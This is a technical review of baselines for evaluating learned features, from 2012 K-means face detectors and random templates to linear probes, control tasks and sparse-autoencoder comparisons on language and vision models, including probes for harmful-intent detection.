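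The 64% figure overstates how well one-level K-means works, because those units came from a smaller collection with more faces. Some of the centroids looked like rough faces and worked as templates. When Coates and colleagues trained one-level K-means on the full collection, it found only edges and arcs, and the best unit scored about 45%.

The paper does not report a control with random weights, or one that fills the second level with 150,000 randomly chosen examples instead of K-means centroids. The second would be a natural test, given the earlier success of random patches. Up to about 150 of the examples could be well-framed faces, and the search with labels might find a good template among them. Without these controls, the paper shows that the complete system produces face units, but not how much of their accuracy comes from clustering at the second level.

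### Why K-means failed in one paper and succeeded in another

In the same year, Le and colleagues found K-means to be a weak baseline, while Coates and colleagues used it very differently and built a successful face detector with it.

| | K-means baseline (Le and colleagues) | Two-level system (Coates and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whole frames shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels | Random 32-by-32 crops |
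| Levels of K-means | 1 | 2 |
| Pooling over similar filters | None reported | After each level |
| Units at the top level | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Hardware, for three days | 1,000 machines | 30 machines |
| Measure | Accuracy at the best of 20 thresholds | Area under the precision-recall curve |
| Best face unit | 72.5% | 86% |

Depth and pooling are the most likely reasons for the difference. On the same 57 million patches, the two-level system scored about 41 points higher than K-means applied directly to pixels. The two systems differ in both depth and pooling, and the paper doesn't give the number of units in the one-level version, so we can't tell how much each contributed. As noted earlier, the small images probably don't explain the difference.

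Bengio and colleagues argue that one level of K-means works on small patches because these contain mostly simple structures such as edges, and a large dictionary can include nearly all of them. It does not work on whole images because they vary in far more ways. If a face can appear in 9 positions, 3 sizes, 5 poses and 4 kinds of lighting, a single level of K-means would need 540 centroids, and each would match only a few faces. Pooling reduces this number because small shifts no longer change the input to the next level. Thiry and colleagues' measurements support the claim about small patches, which varied along far fewer dimensions than they had pixels. Even after whitening, the estimated dimension was about 10% of the maximum.

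The gap between the papers' results is misleading because one reports accuracy and the other precision-recall area. If the outputs for faces and for other images follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 72.5% on the test of Le and colleagues corresponds to a precision-recall area of about 64%, and their best neuron's 81.7% corresponds to about 82%. One-level K-means may therefore have performed about equally well in both papers, and the best units of the two large systems may also have performed similarly. The conversion is rough because the test set of Coates and colleagues had proportionally fewer faces, which lowers the area for an equally good detector.

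### Matching the contestants

A larger system can perform better simply because its classifier has more features. Coates and Ng, in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, tested for this when they added further K-means layers to their one-layer system. Each second-layer filter received 200 first-layer outputs, grouped either at random or because they tended to be active together. The classifier used the features from all the layers, so the two-layer systems gave it as many kinds of feature as a single layer of 4,800 filters.

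| System | CIFAR-10, all labels | CIFAR-10, 400 labels per category |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, 1,600 filters | 78.3% | 64.6% |
| One layer, 4,800 filters | 80.6% | 63.7% |
| Two layers, random groups | 77.6% | 65.8% |
| Two layers, related groups | 81.2% | 69.2% |
| Three layers, related groups | 82.0% | 70.7% |

With all the labels, the second layer appears to add 2.9 points, but widening the first layer alone gives 2.3 of those points. With 400 labels per category, widening does not help, and the two-layer system beats the equally wide single layer by 5.5 points. Coates and Ng warned that scores on the full dataset may reflect the success of the supervised classifier more than the quality of the features. Matching the width matters most when there are many labels, and a test with few labels better shows what the unlabelled training contributed.

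Methods of equal width can need very different amounts of computing. On a harder version of NORB, sparse coding took over 7 hours on 40 processor cores, and the soft threshold took one hour. With random patches at equal width, sparse coding scored 95.0% and the soft threshold scored 93.6%, but with the same amount of computing the soft threshold could use a much larger dictionary. Reporting results at both equal width and equal computing would show whether an algorithm learns better features or only makes better use of a fixed number of units.

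Le and colleagues gave every learner the same computing budget, but that alone did not make the comparison fair. Coates and colleagues built their face detector in three days with 240 processor cores, 1.5% of the 16,000 that Le and colleagues had. The K-means baseline therefore did badly because it had only one level, not because it lacked computing power, and a larger budget could not have made up for the missing levels.

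Comparisons with K-means also need to account for preprocessing and coding. Le and colleagues mention whitening their images, but don't specify whether they whitened the shrunken K-means images too, which could have made a large difference to that baseline. They don't describe how they turned a centroid into a score either. It was probably a graded measure such as distance, because reaching 72.5% takes about 2,850 more correct answers than always answering "no". With hard coding, one centroid out of 30,000 would have had to be the nearest to at least that many of the 13,026 faces.

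Tuning can favour either method. Plain K-means has almost nothing to adjust, while autoencoders need settings such as sparsity and weight decay. In the 2011 comparison, Coates and colleagues retuned these settings for each patch size, but could not practically do so for every number of features and every stride. This incomplete tuning could explain some of the autoencoder's deficit. They also chose the final patch size, stride and whitening by average performance across all the learners. This treated the learners equally but did not give each one its best conditions.

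The readout (how researchers turn units into a score) has to fit the claim. Random patches, like random weights, can work well together in a classifier even if each is a poor detector alone, so a claim about one face unit needs to be tested against a baseline unit selected in the same way. Le and colleagues tested one-level K-means this way, but neither 2012 paper makes the same comparison between the two-level system and their network.

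## Linear filters, from image templates to trained probes

On the 2012 face test, a single untrained patch cut from a YouTube frame scored 74.0%, higher than K-means and all the rival autoencoders. It was the best of 100,000 random patches, according to the appendix of Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), who searched 20 thresholds for each patch, as they did for each neuron.

Each patch t is a template, and its score for a test image x is their cosine similarity, x·t / (‖x‖‖t‖). This is 1 if the two have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the negative of the other. Dividing by ‖x‖ cancels differences in contrast between images. Apart from this division, the score is a weighted sum of the image's pixels, with the template's pixels as the weights.

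### Why a template fails when the object moves

Suppose each image is a row of six pixels, with 0 for grey, 1 for light and −1 for dark. The object is a light pixel with a dark pixel directly to its right. The template shows the object at the second and third pixels. The last column gives the result of a different detector, which subtracts each pixel from its left neighbour and keeps the largest difference.

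| Image | Similarity to the template | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the template's position (0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 2 |
| Object one pixel to the right (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0) | −0.50 | 2 |
| Object two pixels to the right (0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0) | 0.00 | 2 |
| A light dot, not the object (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 1 |

The template gives the dot a higher score than either shifted object. No choice of weights fully solves this. If the object can also wrap around the ends of the row, it has six possible positions. Those six images add up to uniform grey, because each pixel is light once and dark once. The six weighted sums therefore add up to zero whatever the weights, so in at least one position the object scores no higher than a blank image.

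The second detector avoids this problem because it applies a small filter across the whole image and then pools the results, a nonlinear step. A unit that outperforms every template probably also responds to the object in more positions, sizes or poses than one picture can match. Its better performance is therefore indirect evidence of invariance, and it supports the direct tests that Le and colleagues ran on a few shifted, rescaled and turning faces.

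The best of the 100,000 pictures scored 74.0%, but a better linear filter probably exists. The average of many faces and that average minus a typical background are also linear filters, and neither was in the pool. Coates and colleagues trained a linear filter with labels in their own face experiment, and its precision-recall area was 77%. By the rough conversion used earlier, that corresponds to about 79% accuracy on the 2012 test, which would reduce the face neuron's lead from 7.7 points to about 3.

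The test images may instead have favoured the fixed template, because the faces came from a collection in which they are roughly centred. Faces scattered around the frame would probably have lowered the template's score more than the neuron's.

### Three ways to use labels

Linear filters differ in how much information they take from the labels. For a picked template, the labels are used only to choose one of 100,000 pictures and one of 20 thresholds, which is a choice among two million options, or about 21 bits. Its weights all come from unlabelled data.

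With the difference in means, the labels determine every weight. The filter is

w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average of the positive examples and μ₋ is the average of the negatives. The score of a new example h is h·w. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, use a close relative, cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋). This is the 2012 method with class averages in place of photographs.

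Logistic regression fits weights to minimize logistic loss, usually with a penalty on large weights. Unlike the difference in means, it accounts for how the dimensions vary together.

| Text | Activation | Difference in means, w = (1, 0) | Logistic regression, w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| French | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Not French | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Not French | (−2, −2) | −2 | 0 |

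The second number averages zero in both classes, so the difference in means gives it no weight and ranks one French text below a text that isn't French. But the second number tracks the variation that obscures the difference between the classes in the first number, so logistic regression can subtract it and separate the classes perfectly.

With activations of 2,304 numbers, as in Gemma-2-2B, a logistic regression probe can usually fit any labelling of a thousand examples, even a random one, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

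### Reading activations instead of pixels

All three filters also work on a model's activations, but the comparison then has a different meaning, because a linear probe on activations benefits from all the nonlinear steps before it. In the earlier example, no linear filter on pixels could detect "has a horizontal edge", but if a network first squares its filter outputs, a probe needs only one weight on the squared output.

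If a linear filter on pixels performs well, the test is easy. High accuracy from a linear probe on activations shows only that the concept is easy to read at that layer, either because of the model's training or because particular words in the text reveal it. The modern equivalent of the pixel template is a linear classifier on word counts, which doesn't use the model being studied.

An SAE latent is also close to a linear filter, because its encoder takes a weighted sum of the activations before setting low values to zero. If a threshold on the latent separates French from other texts, a linear probe on the same activations could use the encoder direction and do equally well. With plenty of labels, a well-trained probe should therefore match or beat any single latent. An SAE could still do better if labels are scarce or wrong, or if the test examples differ from the training examples, because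 it learned its directions from far more data than the probe has. A probe on several latents can also make distinctions that no linear probe on the activations can, because each latent is set to zero below its own cut-off.

### What a probe learns by itself

A trained probe might score well because it learned the task from its labels, not because the model's activations were organised around the concept. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained each probe a second time on random labels.

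They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever that word appeared. If "cat" was assigned "verb", it counted as a verb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

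| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so nearly all its extra capacity went into memorising. Even the linear probe learned many arbitrary tags, because the first layer makes words easy to identify. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer scored slightly lower on the real task (96.6%), but its selectivity was 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score slightly higher because it makes words easier to identify.

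A control task differs from the random-weight baseline, which randomises the network and keeps the real labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike anything in natural language, because the ideal model for it is a pure memoriser. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has one fixed tag in the control task.

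Selectivity can also rank probes wrongly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It had the worst selectivity in the comparison, but another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that representations cannot help with random labels. If a model's activations identify words clearly, arbitrary word tags become easier to learn, so the score on random tags depends partly on the model.

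Researchers can adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transferred by patching. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. At the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, differences that position alone cannot explain.

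The same check would be useful when comparing probes with SAE latents. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise much more than a single latent, which could raise its score when the training and test examples share words or names.

### Scarce, unbalanced, noisy and shifted data

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., ICML 2025) is the broadest comparison between SAEs and linear probes. It covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. The main results use the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

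The SAE probes were sparse, using only the top 16 or 128 latents. The baselines, which used the activations directly, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, each with ten settings.

For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the highest validation AUC and then measured its test AUC, so that lucky test scores wouldn't count as wins. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC shows how much a practitioner would gain from having an SAE.

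This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data, so when the labels were noisy or the test examples came from a different distribution than the training examples, they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression.

| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | SAE probes chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
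| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test texts | Logistic regression did better |

When training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, SAE probes did better in validation on up to 40 tasks, but the average test score did not rise. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better in these conditions, because a few latents that matched human concepts should have been easier to learn from than thousands of mixed dimensions.

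One shifted task was to detect the phrase "living room" in texts translated into French. One latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one, so its description, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

These results apply mainly to SAEs from one collection, although the researchers repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Newer SAEs may perform only slightly better. The one introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beats earlier SAEs on SAEBench's sparse-probing test but improves only marginally on the 113 tasks.

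### Which tokens the filter reads

Bricken and others reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Their probes took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. This could matter because a threat in the first sentence may have little effect on the last token's activations.

To check, Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same pooling on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes that read only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. With pooling, they won 19.6%. But the baseline was still reading one token, so the researchers gave it access to the whole text as well:

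score = Σ_t a_t (x_t·v)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, v is a linear filter, and the weights a_t add up to one. A second learned filter q sets the weights, giving more to tokens where x_t·q is large. When this baseline was available and each side could choose between pooled and last-token versions, the SAE probes won 8.7%. More than half of their apparent wins had come from reading more of the text. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising SAE results disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

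Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, reported a result more favourable to SAEs in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, where activation monitoring means using a model's internal activations to flag problems such as harmful content. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and tested probes for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on pooled latents generally beat probes on the last token's raw activations, except on film reviews when labels were scarce.

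Their main raw probe read only the last token, and taking the maximum of each raw dimension did not help. A raw dimension mixes many concepts, so its maximum over a text has no clear meaning. They did not report the attention-weighted baseline that more than halved the SAE's wins elsewhere. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the conflicting studies also differ in their classifiers, latents and source activations, so pooling does not fully explain the conflict.

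Tillman and Mossing also tested how well the probes transferred from English to other languages and between conversations and other texts. In two of four comparisons, SAE probes did worse on the new kind of text than raw probes that had scored the same on the familiar kind.

A linear probe with a prompt needed the fewest labels. The researchers added a question after the text, such as whether it contained violence, and probed the last token of the combined text. The question makes the model gather the relevant information before the probe reads it. This adds computation for every text, but it can improve a linear filter without making the filter more complex.

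### How the latent is chosen

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept already had a latent that supposedly detected it. For each concept, a language model wrote examples for a training set of 144 texts, half of them positive. Each test set had about 72 texts, including hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

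| Detector | Use of the labels | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Set all the weights | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Set all the weights | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | None | 0.929 |
| SAE latent, picked with labels | Choose one latent | 0.917 |
| Word counts | Set all the weights | 0.914 |
| SAE latent, picked by its description | None | 0.695 |

The main comparison is between scores of 0.942 and 0.695, but the second detector had no labels. Using the 144 examples only to choose a different latent closed 90% of that gap. The latents could detect most of the concepts fairly well, but choosing them by their descriptions selected the wrong latents. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

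A latent picked with labels is the closest modern equivalent of the 2012 template, since both get their weights from unlabelled data and are then chosen using labels. As evidence about training, it has the same weakness as the template. Korznikov and colleagues warn that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

Word counts scored almost as well as the picked latent, so many of the concepts must have been recognisable from vocabulary. Wu and colleagues note, though, that word counts can also benefit from recurring patterns in machine-written text. A high AUC on this test is weak evidence that a detector depends on anything the model computed.

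Difference in means and the linear probe were statistically tied at detection, but difference in means was much better at steering, where the researchers add the filter's direction to the activations and judge the generated text. On a scale from 0 to 2, difference in means scored 0.239, the latent picked by description 0.165 and the linear probe 0.098. Logistic regression may give large weights to dimensions that only cancel noise, as in the French example, and adding those to the activations does not necessarily produce more of the concept.

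Selecting latents better also improves steering with SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervision to choose and describe latents and came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. This steering result does not change the detection scores.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practically important task, recognising users who want help with something harmful. They expected a probe on a few SAE latents to depend on the essential concepts and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

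They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some harmful prompts also contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for its word count. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and disguises.

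A linear probe on all the activations of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAE itself had discarded useful information, so choosing too few latents was not the only cause. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which combines every active latent. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the lost information mattered mostly when the prompts changed.

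Smith and colleagues could not tell why the latents did worse. "Harmful intent" may depend on human judgement and not reduce to a few simple concepts. The SAE may also have missed or distorted the relevant concepts, or it may represent misleading patterns just as cleanly as useful ones. This experiment and similar results from other groups led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

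Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment was not really a test of SAEs. Even a perfect decomposition into human concepts might not make sparse probes generalise better, because classifiers that use fewer concepts are not necessarily more robust. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that the size of the gap was still evidence against SAEs, because if harmful intent matters and a linear probe can detect it, a useful decomposition should detect it nearly as well.

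Marks's argument weakens the conclusion about sparse probes, but the reconstruction result doesn't depend on sparsity. That result is direct evidence that this SAE lost information a linear filter could use.

The SAE also contributed to the linear probe's success. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents seemed to detect question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, and they removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the probe might have learned the punctuation and done worse on new prompts.

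### Concepts nobody has listed

In all these comparisons, someone had named the concept before the test began. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the goal is to discover the concept. A linear probe can test whether headlines about protests attract more readers, but only after someone has thought of protests, whereas an SAE provides a list of candidate concepts.

They describe a method for finding such hypotheses.

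1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, without using the outcome.
2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome, such as how many readers a headline attracts.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent from the texts that activate it.
4. Label the texts for the described concept and test whether the concept itself predicts the outcome.

The last step makes an imperfect latent less harmful. A "protest" latent that misses half the protest headlines is a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to the right hypothesis, which they then test with fresh labels. In the experiments that Peng and colleagues review, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word sequences or prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

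The effort of labelling examples is a weaker argument for SAEs than the need to name the concept. Tyagi and Heimersheim used 1 to 10 positive examples to train probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. Using all the available negatives, instead of an equally small number, raised average AUC of the best probes by about 0.05. Having a language model write extra positives helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. A probe can therefore start from very few examples, but someone still has to recognise that those examples show the concept.

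Linear probes can also reveal things nobody was looking for. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to discover that, in a dataset of human and machine-written texts, the machine's texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe, trained to detect machine-written text, over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw in the dataset. An SAE still has an advantage here because it splits the signal into several latents that researchers can inspect separately, while a probe gives one combined direction.

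Another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, but its output often differed from the labels in CoLA, a standard test of grammar. Three language models classified 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. This may be because annotators' mistakes influenced the choice of latent but not its weights. The two detectors were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. Logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences.

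*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE on a model that estimates the direction neutrinos come from. The model reads pulses of light recorded by IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice. Some latents tracked the quality and brightness of the signal, but removing them barely changed the estimated direction. This suggested that the model held useful information it was not using.

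The researchers therefore trained a new output on the same activations to predict the size of the model's error. When they kept the 20% of events with the smallest predicted errors, the median error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when they selected events by the best single detector measurement. They had used the SAE to decide what to investigate, but the new output was a supervised predictor. They had also defined quality and brightness in advance from detector measurements, so linear probes could have tested for both.

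Baselines are as necessary for discovery as for detection. Peng and colleagues report that selecting dimensions directly from the text representations produced worse hypotheses than using an SAE. This is evidence that splitting those representations into sparse latents helps. The baselines they list do not include an SAE with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the SAE.

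## Sparse autoencoders against neurons, principal components and other dictionaries

Linear probes learn their weights from labels, so comparing an SAE with them can't show whether the SAE is a good way to find units without labels. A fairer comparison is with other unsupervised methods that build units from the same activations.

### Other ways to get units

The units that take the least compute to obtain are the model's own channels and neurons. Most language models are transformers, whose layers pass information along in a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. A channel is one position in that list. Most layers also contain a block of neurons, called the MLP, which reads from the stream and writes back to it.

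Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible, a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated. If an activation has d numbers, PCA and standard ICA each give at most d units.

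K-means can have any number of centroids but represents each activation with only one. An SAE limited to one active latent would work much the same way. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, with unlimited latents, such an SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly while explaining little about the model.

The last two alternatives also use a dictionary of directions, as an SAE does, but they obtain or use it differently. One copies its directions from sampled activations, as the random-patch dictionaries did with images. The other, classical sparse coding, learns its directions but has no trained encoder, so it solves a separate optimisation problem for every input.

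Suppose a dictionary contains a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (2, 1).

| Method | Outputs for a, b, c | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, using the directions as encoder weights | 2, 1, 2.2 | (3.76, 2.32) |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 0, −0.32, 2.2 | (1.76, 1) |
| Sparse coding, very small penalty | 0.67, 0, 1.67 | (2, 1) |

The single pass switches on all three units because the directions overlap. A trained encoder can reduce this problem by learning its own weights and offsets, but it still computes the whole code at once. Matching pursuit selects the best-fitting direction, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains. Sparse coding fits all the directions together. Unit b is on, slightly negative or off depending on the method, so the same dictionary can give different detectors.

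### Neurons and principal components

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) compared SAE latents with random directions, PCA and ICA. A language model described each unit from text that activated it, then used the description to predict the unit's activity on other text. The predictions matched actual activity better for SAE latents than for the alternatives. This test measures how easy a unit is to describe, not how well it detects a concept chosen in advance.

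Karvonen and colleagues later ran a similar test on Gemma-2 models. Given only a description of a unit, a language model had to identify which of 14 passages would activate it. SAE latents scored significantly higher than MLP neurons, principal components and residual-stream channels.

SAEBench also included PCA in its 35 classification tasks, fitting it to 200 million activations and treating every component as a latent. The SAEs did better than PCA, and their lead grew substantially as the number of units in the probe rose from one to five. The SAEs also clearly beat a probe on the residual stream's own channels. That probe averaged 65% accuracy at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

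SAEBench ranks units by mean difference, which favours units with large outputs and may put PCA at a disadvantage. Principal components differ greatly in scale because the first ones capture the most variation, so a good detector among the later components could rank too low to be chosen. Ranking units by their individual accuracy on the training examples would remove this problem.

### One component for two properties

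The neutrino study gives a more detailed comparison. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on 256-number summaries of individual events. In some events, nearly all the light pulses are flagged "auxiliary", meaning the detector did not fully record them and they are more likely to be noise. In clean events, fewer than 5% are flagged.

One SAE latent responded to bright, clean events and another to auxiliary ones. The tenth PCA component showed a similar pattern but combined the two properties in a single direction. The table gives the AUC on events not used to find the units.

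| Events to detect | Tenth principal component | SAE latent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.846 | 0.911 |
| Mostly auxiliary | 0.847 | 0.840 |
| High total charge (bright) | 0.848 | 0.532 |

When the researchers compared events that were similar in other respects, such as the number of pulses, the SAE's lead on clean events stayed about the same (0.787 to 0.727).

Combining the properties in one principal component did little harm to detection because high values can indicate one kind of event and low values the other. An SAE latent cannot go below zero, so the SAE needs a separate latent for each kind. Separate latents are still useful for naming the two properties or changing one without the other.

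The last row is unfair to the SAE because the researchers included that latent for its average output, which rises with brightness, although it detects individual events poorly. Their bright-clean latent separated bright from dim events within the clean group with an AUC of 0.821, so the SAE may well have contained a better brightness detector.

The separation was also less stable than it appears in the table. A similar bright-clean latent appeared in all four training runs and passed the study's tests in three, but the auxiliary latent passed in only one. PCA has no random starting weights, so it would find the same components every time from the same data.

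### Directions copied from activations

In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) build a dictionary without training any weights. They go through a sample of activations and use matching pursuit to reconstruct each one from the entries already in the dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, they scale the activation to length one and add it to the dictionary. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary.

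Every direction has a label, the text and token that produced it. In a dictionary for Llama 3.1 70B, a direction copied from the word "surprising" responded to expressions of surprise. But the labels can mislead. Another direction, copied from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, responded to offers of help, especially with homework. The researchers picked these examples by hand.

The method took about 1% of an SAE's training time and used 1.2 million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions for the SAEs. Leask and colleagues cut the copied dictionary to a fixed size, then measured how much worse the model's predictions became when reconstructions replaced its activations. On two small Pythia models, copied directions generally did better than the standard SAE with a size penalty, but worse than newer SAEs that keep only the k largest latents (TopK). On Gemma-2-2B, they did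 much worse than SAEs.

On the small models, then, copied data could do most of what a basic SAE does, much as random patches came close to learned dictionaries on images. The Gemma result suggests that training matters more in a larger model. Neither result measures concept detection. Leask and colleagues ran SAEBench's probing test but advised strong caution about the scores, partly because the units in their dictionaries can have negative outputs. They also did not test a dictionary of randomly chosen activations, which would have shown whether selecting the hard-to-reconstruct ones helps.

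### Solving for the code of each input

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the SAE's encoder with sparse coding. For each activation, their method, ConSDL, minimizes reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the outputs, as the sparse coding of image patches did, but it allows no negative outputs. It approximates the solution in a fixed number of steps, usually 30. Denil's analysis of image features showed that the first step of a closely related algorithm is a linear filter followed by a threshold, which is much like an SAE encoder. The later steps correct for overlap between directions. ConSDL then recalculates the sizes of the active outputs without the penalty, because the penalty makes them too small. Finally, it updates the dictionary, penalizing directions that are active together and nearly parallel.

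An SAE can learn the right directions while its encoder misestimates how active each one is. Choi and colleagues showed this with artificial 768-dimensional activations, built from 3,072 known directions with about 60 active at a time. A standard SAE's learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones, but its encoder's outputs had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true amounts. Keeping the dictionary but solving for each code instead of using the encoder raised the correlation to 0.98.

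With 12,288 true directions, a TopK SAE learned a poor dictionary, reaching a similarity of only 0.18, and solving for better codes brought no improvement. ConSDL recovered both the directions and the amounts almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including those where some directions were much rarer than others.

The researchers then tested single units on two vision models: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They used six image collections covering objects, scenes, food, textures and facial emotions. For each category, the task was to distinguish its images from all the others in the same collection.

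1. Use 50 training images per category to choose units.
2. Divide each unit's output by its average when active, so that large outputs get no advantage.
3. Rank the units by the absolute difference between their average outputs on positive and negative images.
4. For k = 1, use the absolute output of the top unit as the score. For k = 5, fit a logistic regression to the top five.
5. Calculate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) on the full validation or test set, then average over the collections.

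Step 2 avoids the scale problem in SAEBench's ranking. Each category makes up 0.1% of the images in ImageNet's validation set, so random guessing would score about 0.001.

Every dictionary in the table has 12,288 directions, with about 128 active at a time. The scores are averages over three training runs. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between matching directions from different runs on CLIP.

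| Dictionary | CLIP, k = 1 | CLIP, k = 5 | DINOv2, k = 1 | DINOv2, k = 5 | Agreement on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| MP-SAE | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| iSAE | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
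| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents instead of the number for each input. A Matryoshka SAE trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one, and MP-SAE uses matching pursuit.

ConSDL had the best single units on CLIP but not on DINOv2, where it ranked sixth of seven at k = 5. On 113 language tasks, its AUC at k = 1 was 0.73 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on GPT-2 Small, both within 0.01 of the best. Solving for each code clearly improved the codes on artificial data but did not consistently produce better detectors.

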